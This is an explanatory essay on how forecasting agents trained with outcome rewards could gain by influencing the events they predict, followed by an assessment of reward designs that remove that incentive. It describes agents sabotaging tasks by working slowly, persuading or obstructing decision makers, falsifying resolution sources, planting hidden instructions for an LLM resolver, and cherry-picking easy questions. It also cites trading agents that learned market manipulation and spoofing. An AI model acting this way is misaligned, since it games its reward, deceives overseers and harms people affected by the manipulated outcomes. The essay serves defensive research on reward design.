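A forecaster that only outputs a probability can influence an event only through people who read it. But developers give language models tools, so an agent may be able to send messages, publish posts, place trades or run software while it works on a question. If the outcome is still undecided, the agent can use these tools to change how likely the event is and then truthfully report the new probability.

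The best-scoring forecast in the bank example misled its readers, but an agent that acts before it forecasts can score well without misleading anyone. If it pushes many events to a 95% chance and reports 95% for each, about 95% of them will happen. Its forecasts are then well calibrated, so checking them against the outcomes reveals no problem.

### The reward for making events predictable

Suppose the reward is 1 minus the Brier score. For an event with chance q, an honest forecaster has an expected reward of

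1 − q(1 − q).

When the event has a 50% chance of happening, the agent's expected reward is 0.75. If the agent raises the chance to 95% or lowers it to 5% before forecasting, its expected reward rises to 0.9525. That increase of 0.2025 is about eight times what Turtel and colleagues' Polymarket forecaster gained from training.

The agent earns the same reward for causing the event as for preventing it, so it does best by choosing whichever is easier, whatever people want. Suppose the question is whether a city council will approve a new bus route by the end of the month, and the chance is 50%. Approval requires a majority of the councillors, but a "no" requires only a delay, which a procedural complaint might cause. Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline, and delaying a plan is often easier than carrying it out, so the incentive would probably favour obstruction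 more often than help.

An agent with only a little influence has a different incentive. Shifting the chance by a small amount δ changes the expected reward by

δ(2q − 1) + δ².

Raising an event's chance from 50% to 55% gains only 0.0025. Raising it from 80% to 85% gains 0.0325, while lowering it from 80% to 75% costs 0.0275. A weak agent therefore gains most by making likely events slightly more likely and unlikely events slightly less likely.

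Other strictly proper scores have the same problem. When the forecast is honest, the expected score equals the strictly convex function G from the formula for proper scores. From any probability between 0 and 1, G increases in at least one direction, so the agent can raise its expected score by moving the event's probability that way. A trainer can choose an asymmetric score that rewards moves in one direction more than the other, but can't choose one that removes the reward in both directions.

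Subtracting the group average in GRPO doesn't remove this incentive, even if all the rollouts share one outcome. Suppose one of four rollouts sends an email that raises the chance of an event from 50% to 95%, and then reports 95%. The other three have no information about the email and report 50%. The expected rewards are 0.9525 for the first rollout and 0.75 for each of the others, with an average of 0.801. The first therefore gets an expected advantage of +0.152, and the others get −0.051 each. The published forecast in the earlier calculation made the event more predictable for the whole group, but here only the rollout that sent the email can account for the changed chance in its forecast. The email would have no effect on the outcome in a backtest, because the event has already resolved.

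### How an agent could raise its score

The most direct way for an agent to make its forecast come true is to change the event itself, which is easy when one person controls the outcome. In October 2025, people had bet about $84,000 on which words would be said during an earnings call of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. According to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended the call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a law firm's summary of US policy, notes that events controlled by one or a few people are particularly open to manipulation. A software agent could have this kind of control without any unusual powers. If a company asks its coding agent whether a release will be ready by Friday, the agent can forecast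 "no" and work slowly.

An agent can also persuade the people who decide the outcome, and this may be hard to distinguish from good research. Suppose the question is whether a ministry will publish a report this week, and the agent emails the press office to ask. A human forecaster might do the same. But the email could remind the office to publish, and the agent would learn from the reply that the reminder had worked. The reward would then reinforce sending such emails, both because they provide information and because they influence the outcome.

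An agent can change the recorded outcome without changing the event by interfering with the source or the resolver. Since the reward depends on the recorded outcome, a false record earns the same reward as a real change and may be much easier to produce. The agent could target a sensor, an online database or a reporter. When the resolver is a language model that reads the news, as in *Future-as-Label*, an agent that can publish could put a false report where the resolver will find it. It could also hide instructions to the resolver in the page it publishes.

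An agent that can choose its questions can raise its reward without influencing any events. Suppose half the available questions have a chance of 50% and the rest a chance of 95%. Answering all of them honestly earns 0.851 on average, while answering only the 95% questions earns 0.9525. Choosing questions this way does no direct harm to anyone outside the training run, but it makes the agent look better without improving its forecasts. It also works in backtests, where the other methods fail.

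### Rewarding an agent for trading profit

A trainer could instead let the agent trade on a prediction market and reward its profit. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. An agent that buys one at price m has an expected profit of q − m, where q is the probability of the event, so it gains by making the event more likely. If it holds 10,000 contracts bought at 50 cents, raising the probability from 50% to 95% adds $4,500 to its expected profit, and lowering it to 5% subtracts $4,500. The incentive grows with the number of contracts, whereas under the Brier score an honest forecaster can gain at most 0.25 per question by influencing the event.

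Rewarding profit also encourages an agent to influence different events than rewarding accuracy does. The table shows what an honest forecaster and a trader would each gain by making an event certain to happen, if the trader had first bought contracts at a price equal to the event's original probability.

| Original chance | Gain in expected Brier reward | Profit per dollar staked |
|---|---|---|
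| 0.5% | 0.005 | $199 |
| 2.5% | 0.024 | $39 |
| 20% | 0.16 | $4 |
| 50% | 0.25 | $1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | $0.25 |
| 95% | 0.048 | $0.05 |

A forecaster gains most by determining the outcome of a question that could go either way, whereas a trader gains most by causing an event that almost nobody expected. The forecaster can already earn nearly the maximum reward on such an unlikely event by predicting that it won't happen.

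A trader can also make money without affecting the event. If it buys at 50 cents, spreads a rumour and sells at 60 cents, it keeps the difference whatever happens later. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated an election betting market to see how far one large bettor could move the price. Each simulated bettor combined a noisy signal of public opinion with an earlier belief, and the price moved with the balance of buy and sell orders. A large bettor with a biased view shifted the price temporarily, in proportion to its share of the market's money. The shift was larger and lasted longer when other bettors followed the crowd or learned slowly. The large bettor in this model was mistaken rather than deceitful, but a manipulator's orders would move the price in the same way.

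Older markets limited this kind of pressure by capping each trader's position. Smart and colleagues contrast PredictIt's $3,500 cap with Kalshi's 2024 announcement that it could accept single trades of up to $100 million.

The same problem can affect a forecaster that never trades for profit. If the trainer scores forecasts against a later market price instead of the outcome, a forecaster with access to the market can push the price towards its own forecast.

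### Trading agents that learned to manipulate

The closest evidence that training can teach this kind of influence comes from simulated financial markets. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes how Shearer and colleagues trained an agent for profit in 2022, and the agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. A benchmark is a published figure, calculated from market activity, that determines who pays whom in other contracts. It settles those contracts the way a resolution source settles a forecasting question, so the agent in effect learned to interfere with a resolution.

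Another simulation adds a language model. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, trained a small trading program in a market that replayed real Nasdaq orders. Every 30 seconds or so, the program chose how many shares to buy or sell and how positive or negative a social media post about the stock should be, and Llama 3.2 wrote the post. About once a minute, a second trader read a random sample of posts, classified their sentiment, and traded on the assumption that the price would soon follow it. The first program's reward was the percentage change in the value of its holdings. It was given no instruction to mislead anyone and no description of what its two outputs meant.

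Byrd compared this arrangement with one in which the program could trade but not post. Posting raised its average daily profit from about $533 to $803. Profit rose for seven of the nine securities, and the second trader's losses grew by 14%. He concluded that the program had learned to slant its posts so that the second trader moved prices in its favour.

The result is plausible but not conclusive. Profits varied by thousands of dollars between trials, and if all 180 trials in each arrangement were independent, the increase would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. Both arrangements used the same trading days, so comparing their profits day by day might give a clearer answer. Byrd measured the effect only on the hour of trading that the program had trained on. The second trader was an easy target because it never learned to distrust the posts.

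In an earlier simulation that involved no language, Byrd found in 2022 that a profit-seeking program could discover spoofing through trial and error. Spoofing is the illegal practice of placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to give a false impression of demand.

In these experiments, the learning program was rewarded for profit and was not a language model. In the 2025 simulation, Llama wrote the posts, but it received no reward and its weights did not change. The experiments therefore show that a program can learn manipulation from a reward without anyone asking for it, but not how readily a language model would learn it from a reward for accurate forecasts.

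### People who tried to settle their own bets

Recent betting scandals show how many outcomes people can influence, and how little effort it can take. The best documented case concerns a missile that hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh on March 10, 2026. Bettors had staked more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under Polymarket's rules an intercepted missile did not count. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes what happened after Fabian reported the impact for the Times of Israel.

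The first person to email Fabian politely asked him to correct the report, claiming that the object was only a fragment of an interceptor. More requests followed, along with a forged screenshot in which he appeared to agree. One bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for getting the report changed. Finally, someone who claimed they could lose $900,000 threatened Fabian's life and his family. Fabian refused to change the report and went to the police. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

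An agent with an email account could have written the first messages. They contained a specific factual claim and a reasonable-sounding request, and the sender needed no special access.

Polymarket used a map by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research organisation, to settle bets on the fighting in Ukraine. In November 2025, someone with access edited the map, which briefly showed a Russian advance that had not happened. A market on whether Russia would capture an intersection in the city of Myrnohrad by the middle of that month then resolved yes. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout*, people had traded more than $1.3 million in that market, and some winners reportedly earned returns of up to 33,000%.

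The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that the edit was unauthorised but does not mention betting. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* infers a betting motive from the edit's timing.

In another case, tampering is suspected but unproven. On April 15, 2026, a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded a sudden rise in temperature that no other station in the area recorded. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a trader had staked $119 on a high temperature that day and made a profit of $21,398. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. The French weather service complained to the police about possible tampering, and traders online speculated that someone had heated the sensor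 with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. Polymarket then switched to a sensor at another airport.

In the other case, plays of Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" rose by almost 70% in a day in late June 2026, taking it to the top of Spotify's US daily chart. Traders on Kalshi had recently given it a 2.5% chance of being June's most-streamed song. The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) reports that Spotify removed about 500,000 plays, many of them by bots. Kalshi had already paid the winners. Consequence's *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams* notes that the accusation that bettors ran the bots is unconfirmed. The bots did play the song, so the case falls somewhere between changing an event and falsifying the record of it.

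Some people already bet on events they can influence. Deseret News (2026) reports that Kalshi fined and suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own elections. The complaint was about the bets themselves, but a candidate who bets on losing could win the bet by losing the election on purpose.

These cases are weaker evidence about accuracy rewards than they appear, because most of the money came from long shots. The Paris trader's profit implies a probability of roughly 0.55%. A forecaster that believed this probability could have gained at most 0.0055 in Brier reward by heating the sensor, which is a very small incentive. The incentive would have been similarly small for the Myrnohrad map, where a return of 33,000% implies a probability of about 0.3%.

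The missile report is a closer match. Even after an event has happened, a dispute over how to resolve the question can leave it near even odds, and a single article may decide it. An accuracy reward gives an agent the strongest incentive to influence the resolution when the odds are near even, and in these cases an email may be enough to do it.

### How far an agent could reach

The most natural objection is that one agent can't start a war or decide an election. Most forecasting questions are about events of that kind, so influence would add little to the agent's average reward. If it could raise the probability of the event from 50% to 95% in only one question in 100, its average reward would rise by 0.002, far too little to notice in its overall score.

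But GRPO can reinforce this behaviour even if it has little effect on the average, because the rollout that acts still gets an advantage of about +0.15 on that one question in 100. If the behaviour then carries over to other questions, the agent may try it where more is at stake.

Small events are also becoming more common in forecasting data. Prediction markets offer bets on one intersection or one airport's temperature, which human question writers have little reason to ask about. Automatic question writers, such as Bosse and colleagues' system, can produce many more such questions. Trainers who want fast feedback will also prefer questions that resolve within a day or two, and these often concern minor events with a single source.

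Many copies of one model could together influence larger events than a single copy could. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and each copy can raise it by only 0.1 percentage points, for example by posting an argument online. A copy acting alone raises its expected reward from 0.76 to 0.7602. If 300 copies act and their effects add up, the chance reaches 90%, and each copy that forecasts this has an expected reward of 0.91. The copies don't have to communicate, because each can infer on its own that it should push the likelier outcome.

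However, training would teach this joint behaviour only weakly. A rollout that posts nothing but expects the other copies to post benefits as much as one that joins in, so the advantage of taking part is close to zero. If copies do act together, the more likely reason is that the model learned the habit on small events, where one rollout's action made a clear difference, and then applied it everywhere.

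A reward can also reinforce an action that influences an event only after the model has tried that action. Byrd's program posted after every trade, so it was almost certain to learn what effect posts had. A language model might never try contacting a city councillor. This is a good reason to expect little influence from agents that only search and read. The reason is weaker for agents that routinely send messages, because ordinary enquiries can have effects the agent didn't plan.

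The other common objection, that tampering would be detected, is weaker for forecasters trained this way. In several known cases, a large or unusual bet first attracted attention. A forecaster that earns its reward in training places no bet, so outsiders could notice only the interference itself. Tampering often leaves traces, such as a temperature rise at only one weather station, and the known cases came to light within days, but any cases that nobody noticed are missing from that record.

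Manipulation also has to be detected before the model is rewarded. Kalshi paid out before Spotify removed the false plays, and the Myrnohrad market resolved before the map returned to normal. In a daily training loop like Han and colleagues', the false outcome would have changed the model's weights by the time a correction arrived two days later.

Even if the trainer catches the agent in time, the penalty has to be large enough to deter it. An agent that gains 0.2025 points by settling a question with even odds, and has a 10% chance of getting caught, still benefits on average unless the penalty exceeds about 2 points. That is twice the difference in score between a perfect forecast and the worst possible one.

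Unlike a betting platform, which can't see what its customers do elsewhere, a trainer can store every message and command the agent sends. These records would expose a forged report or an attempt to break into a database. A polite question to a press office is harder to judge, because the record looks the same whether the agent was seeking information or a particular answer.

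## Designs that remove the reward for influence

Monitoring cannot catch every attempt to influence an outcome, so some researchers have looked for rewards that give a forecaster no reason to try. Most of these designs predate language models trained with outcome rewards, and the experiments on them used very small programs. Each design removes the reward for only some ways of influencing the outcome.

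### Scoring only hidden forecasts

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring a forecast only if nobody reads it. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, and they call one rewarded this way a counterfactual oracle. After the oracle gives its forecast, a random draw permanently hides the forecast from people with some small probability. If the forecast is hidden, a program waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper score. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its episode ends before people read the forecast.

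The forecast affects the reward only when it cannot affect the event. Let q₀ be the chance of the event when nobody sees the forecast. Since q₀ does not depend on the forecast, the usual proof applies, and forecasting q₀ gives the highest expected reward.

In the earlier bank example, suppose the chance of a run is 18% if the newspaper publishes no forecast. A counterfactual oracle would report 18%, and publishing that forecast would raise the chance to 19.5%. The forecast would be slightly wrong, but much less wrong than the 5% forecast that an ordinary Brier reward favours.

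Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was hidden, the profits were 25, 24 and so on down to 0. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden cases, and its error on those fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after the network published a forecast of 6. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The experiment had no comparison network rewarded for published forecasts, so it shows the design's loss of accuracy more clearly than its protection against manipulation.

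Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, show why the incentive disappears. Their diagrams use arrows for causal influence and mark which quantities the system chooses and which it tries to maximise. For a forecaster whose published forecasts are scored, the arrows include

forecast → world → reward.

The forecaster can therefore gain by changing the world. The diagram of a counterfactual oracle contains two copies of the world, one in which people read the forecast and one in which they don't:

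forecast → world with readers

world without readers → reward

The forecast still has a direct arrow to the reward, because the score compares the forecast with the outcome. But the forecast no longer has a path to the reward that runs through the world.

This holds only if the forecast is the system's only output. If an agent also sends an email, the email affects both copies of the world, because it goes out whether or not the forecast is hidden. The agent is then fully rewarded again for making events predictable.

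### What hiding forecasts costs

If the trainer hides 5% of forecasts and scores only those, 10,000 scored forecasts require 200,000 live questions. The trainer could reduce this number by teaching most of the skill in backtests and using hidden live forecasts only to keep the model up to date. The trainer must also choose which forecasts to hide at random, and will therefore sometimes hide one that people badly need, such as a warning about an epidemic.

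The forecasts that people do read describe what would happen if nobody read them. This is often what people want from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes the predictions will prove self-defeating. But a hospital manager deciding how many beds to prepare needs a forecast that accounts for the public's reaction to the warning, because the number of patients depends on it.

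The design also requires keeping hidden forecasts from leaking, though occasional leaks of a bare probability do little harm. If one in ten hidden forecasts reached the bank's depositors, the best report would fall only from 18% to about 17.3%. A subtler leak occurs if people respond to a hidden forecast by asking another model the same question. The first model would then do best by predicting what happens when people read the other model's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking a second model after a forecast has been hidden.

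The scoring program must be able to find the answer without help, and the oracle must be unable to manipulate it, which limits the questions people can ask. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment even when the prediction is hidden.

Holtman describes a version that never hides a real forecast. The system plans as if its users will see a blank screen, then shows them the answer it chose. It has to predict how people behave without an answer, but its data contain no such cases. Holtman suggests learning this from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. The design also needs a system that plans with an explicit model of the world, so a trainer can't simply add it to GRPO.

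Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the system's output to a short list of safe answers. For a forecaster, this could mean publishing a probability rounded to the nearest 5% with no explanation. That would prevent a persuasive essay but would not stop the bank forecaster from answering 5% instead of 20%. The proposal also assumes that the system optimizes only for its next answer, since a series of answers that are harmless on their own could together form a harmful message.

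### Forecasts for each possible response

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each response that people might choose. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak and any other forecast allows it, so no single forecast can be correct. Two conditional forecasts can both be correct if they put the chance of many infections at 100% without distancing and 0% with it.

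Conditional forecasts solve this problem only if the listed responses are the only way the forecast can affect the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a professor who asks how much he would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. If the options do not specify the dish, a pessimistic forecast could make him order something cheap, which he would enjoy less. In the bank example, a forecast for each decision the central bank might make would not be enough, because depositors also read the forecast and react to it directly.

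Scoring is harder because only the chosen response produces an outcome. The published version of *Joint Scoring Rules* illustrates this with an intensive care unit. For a certain type of patient, the risk of death is 90% with ordinary care and 20% with extra care. If the forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the hospital provides extra care and the expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it instead reports a 95% risk with extra care, the hospital sees no benefit and provides ordinary care. The false forecast is never scored because no patient receives extra care, and the honest 90% forecast earns a better (lower) expected score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

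Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary score, apart from trivial ones such as a constant reward, favours correct forecasts for every way people might choose between responses. This holds even if the forecasts affect the outcome only through the response people choose. The paper describes several ways around this limit, each of which requires something more from the trainer.

One design rewards the forecaster for good results as well as accuracy. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies how to pay an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. Paying in proportion to how well the action turns out encourages the expert to recommend the best one, but many inaccurate forecasts would lead to the same choice. Boeken and colleagues therefore add an accuracy reward too small to change which action is best. In the hospital example, suppose survival earns 1 point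 and accuracy earns 0.5 × (1 − Brier score). Honest forecasts then have an expected reward of 0.8 for survival plus 0.42 for accuracy, or 1.22, while the false forecast gets 0.1 plus 0.455, or about 0.56.

The trainer must be able to judge how good each outcome is and know roughly how much the options differ. The forecaster also has a stake in the result. This is harmless if it can only make forecasts, but it would give a forecaster with tools a reason to pursue the result by other means.

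A different solution is to score only (p − q)², the part of the expected Brier score that measures honesty, and leave out the q(1 − q) that makes predictable events attractive. If n similar events follow the same forecast p, and a share s of them happen, then

(p − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

is an unbiased estimate of (p − q)². Suppose the newspaper publishes 5% for 100 similar banks and 16 suffer runs. The estimate is 0.011. If it publishes 20% and 20 suffer runs, the estimate is −0.002, which is better, so the forecaster no longer gains by understating the risk.

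This method works even if people react to the forecast in ways that nobody listed. It also removes most of the reward for making events predictable by acting on them, although an agent that was unsure of q might still act to make q easier to estimate. However, the trainer needs several independent outcomes for each forecast. An election happens only once, and bank runs are not independent because they spread from one bank to another. Every honest forecast also has an expected score of zero, so if 10% and 90% are both fixed points, the score gives the model no reason to choose the one that avoids the run.

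The trainer can also have people choose their responses to forecasts at random and divide each score by the probability of the response chosen. If the hospital withheld extra care from a random 1% of patients, each of those patients' scores would be multiplied by 100. On average, every forecast would then count equally, and the model would gain nothing by influencing the choice. But few hospitals would withhold a treatment that works, and the less often they withheld it, the more data the trainer would need.

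### Audits and competition

Chan considers penalizing forecasts that fail an audit. The chance of failing grows with the distance between the forecast and the true probability. For the bank, an expected penalty of 4.5 times the squared distance from 20% would move the best report from 5% to 18.5%. A larger penalty would move it closer to 20% but never all the way, because a tiny misstatement adds almost nothing to the expected penalty while still bringing some reward for influence.

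The problem disappears if the trainer drops the accuracy score and gives a constant reward minus the penalty. The model then does best by reporting honestly and gains nothing by making the event more predictable. Chan doubts that anyone could impose such a penalty on an algorithm, but during training the trainer can subtract it from the reward. Chan's other objection is more serious. The auditor has to know the true probability, and a trainer who knew it would not need the forecast.

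Competition avoids this requirement by comparing forecasters with one another. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson makes the contest zero-sum by rewarding each forecaster with its own score minus the average score of its rivals. If the event becomes easier to predict, everyone's score improves and the differences stay the same.

The hospital also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main proof, it believes the most favourable forecast for each option. Suppose one forecaster reports a 95% risk with extra care and its rival honestly reports 20%. The hospital provides extra care, and the dishonest forecaster loses by 0.75² = 0.56 points. If both report 95%, the hospital provides ordinary care and they tie. But either could then beat the other by 0.56 points by switching to the honest forecast, so the shared lie is unstable. Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain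 by changing its report, the decision maker takes the best action and gets honest forecasts for it.

Hudson also proves that any symmetric score with this property must be zero-sum, and concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. GRPO comes close to an exception, because without the division by the group's spread, its advantages are a zero-sum score: each rollout's advantage equals (1 − 1/G) times the difference between its reward and the average reward of the others. This is why influence shared by the whole group cancelled out in the earlier bank calculation. A trainer could extend this to conditional forecasts by having each rollout forecast every option and scoring all rollouts on the option people choose.

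The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasts contain errors, and the most favourable of eight noisy forecasts is often the most mistaken. An optimistic decision maker would therefore tend to choose options that are hard for the model to assess. Averaging the forecasts reduces this problem, but with three or more forecasters, averaging can leave them all understating the best option, and no single forecaster can then correct the average.

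Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial world of eight actions and eight outcomes. Training deliberately rewarded each network for its effect on the decision maker's choice. With an ordinary score, the networks became very accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same point. With a zero-sum score, accuracy and results both kept improving.

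In another test, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Training with two differing forecasts from the same network removed the manipulation faster and more completely than training without any reward for influence. Hudson compares training without that reward to training on historical data. Training with two identical forecasts did no better than training without the reward. These results support the theory, but the networks had no tools and did not use language.

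Competition, like subtracting the group average, does not deter an agent that acts in secret, because its rivals cannot account for its action in their forecasts.

### Scores that do not reward harm

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, worry that a market on terrorist attacks could encourage terrorism, or that a company's internal market on a product launch could encourage sabotage. They identify all the proper scores under which a forecaster never gains by making things worse for the person who asked for the forecast.

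For a yes-or-no question, a simple score of this kind is the negative Brier score plus 1 point if the harmful event does not happen. An honest forecaster's expected reward is then

(1 − q) − q(1 − q) = (1 − q)²,

which always falls as the harm becomes more likely. With any bonus smaller than 1 point, a forecaster could still gain by turning a very likely attack into a certain one.

This score rewards the forecaster for preventing the harm, whatever methods it uses. The trainer also has to decide for each question which outcome is worse. That is easy for a terrorist attack but difficult for a disputed bus route or most elections.

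Shi and colleagues also show that, with n participants, the organiser may have to pay on the order of n times as much with this protection as without it. This is a serious problem for a prediction market but not for a training run, where the rewards are points rather than money.

A bigger obstacle for trainers is that GRPO would cancel the bonus. All rollouts on a real question share one outcome, so either all of them get the extra point or none do, and subtracting the group average removes it. A rollout that secretly caused the harm would have the same advantage as it would without the bonus. The bonus could work in a simulation where each rollout has its own outcome, or with a baseline that does not depend on the outcome.

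### Keeping the forecaster away from the event

A trainer can also keep an ordinary proper score and separate the forecaster from the events it predicts. If the model trains only on backtests, the outcomes are already settled and nothing it does can change them. Everitt and colleagues expect a system trained on fixed answers to keep acting after release as if its answers had no effect. Backtests alone cannot guarantee this, because an honest model and a score-maximising one earn the same reward on them.

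Removing tools that can change the outside world protects against influence regardless of the model's motives. Forecasting requires reading, but it does not require emailing, posting, trading or running programs on other people's computers. Even web access can change the outside world, because opening a link may submit a form or add to a view count. Using an archive or a set of recorded search results instead avoids this, and also keeps the model from seeing outcomes.

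Agents that must act need a different reward. A company can ask a separate forecaster whether its coding agent will finish a release by Friday, and reward the agent only for the quality of its work. Companies should also be cautious about building an acting agent from a model trained to forecast live events, because behavior learned in that training could carry over.

Separation doesn't stop people from acting on the forecasts. Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, describes a hypothetical case in which several AI companies ask a model whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The model predicts that most will speed up. Each company then speeds up too, to avoid being left behind, which makes the forecast correct.

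The same thing could happen with a model that had no incentive to influence anyone, if forecasts of caution and of haste were both fixed points. Of these reward designs, only those that include a judgement about outcomes can determine which forecast is better for society. Conditional forecasts would help because they could show the companies what would happen if every company kept to its schedule.

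### Rewarding a forecast with the next forecast

Arun's main proposal concerns questions that take a long time to resolve. Arun imagines a model that pursues only rewards that arrive soon after it answers. In training, it received outcome rewards only for forecasts up to about a month ahead, and a judge model graded its longer forecasts immediately. It therefore answers a three-month question with polished reasoning meant to earn a high grade from a judge, even though it could make a better forecast.

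Recursive forecasting divides the wait into shorter steps. In Arun's example, the question is who will win an election on November 7, 2032.

| Date | What the model forecasts | What determines its reward |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | What its September forecast will say | The September forecast |
| September 7 | What its October forecast will say | The October forecast |
| October 7 | Who will win | The election result |

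The October forecast is scored against the result, so the model should report the true probability. In September, it should then report the average of the forecasts it might make in October. If new polls are equally likely to lead to an October forecast of 70% or 50%, the best September forecast is 60%. The same reasoning applies in August. If the October forecast weren't scored against the result, the model could report 50% every month and get a perfect score.

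The method closely resembles temporal difference learning, an established technique that updates each estimate towards the next one. If the August forecast is 50% and the September forecast is 60%, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the August estimate to 51%. Arun emphasises explaining the rewards to a model that can already forecast, so that it has a reason to try. The post does not report an experiment.

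Small biases can accumulate along the chain. If the model is 2 percentage points too optimistic at each step, the October forecast is 2 points too high, the September forecast 4 and the August forecast 6. With weekly steps over three months, the first forecast would be about 26 points too high. Training should reduce the bias, because each forecast is higher than the one that follows. The reward for each step must also depend only on that step. Otherwise, a model could increase its total reward by keeping its September forecast close to the August one, so that both appeared accurate.

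Recursive forecasting does not remove the reward for influence, and Arun lists conditions that limit its use. The final result must be trustworthy, since a model that expects someone to falsify the result will predict the falsified version. The forecast must also have little effect on the outcome. Arun warns that this is much harder to ensure if the model acts in the world between forecasts.

People should not use the forecasts as a target for training another system either. If a company rewarded an agent whenever the forecaster predicted the agent would pass a safety audit, the agent could learn to tamper with the audit. Finally, the forecaster has to believe it will receive the promised rewards. If it thinks the exercise is only a test, it may go back to writing whatever looks good, so developers need a record of keeping such promises.

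### Which routes each design blocks

The table compares what each design does about influence through readers and through the model's own actions, including tampering with the record.

| Design | Influence through readers | Influence through the model's own actions | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring only hidden forecasts | No reward | Still rewarded | Hidden forecasts stay hidden |
| Conditional forecasts with an ordinary score | Rewarded for steering the choice | Still rewarded | A complete list of responses |
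| Estimating (p − q)² from similar events | No reward | Mostly unrewarded | Several independent outcomes per forecast |
| Constant reward with audits | No reward | Mostly unrewarded | An auditor who knows the true probability |
| Zero-sum competition | No reward | Still rewarded | Equally informed forecasters |
| Scores that do not reward harm | Rewarded only if beneficial | Rewarded only if beneficial | A judgement about which outcome is worse |
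| Training only on backtests | No reward | No reward | Good behaviour carries over after release |
| No tools that can change the outside world | Still rewarded in live training | Not possible | Research from stored documents |
| Recursive forecasting | Still rewarded | Still rewarded | A trustworthy final result |

Hidden forecasts and competition within a group fit current training methods best, but neither addresses influence through the model's own actions. The scores that do address it require information that trainers rarely have, so in practice the main protection against such actions is limiting the model's tools.
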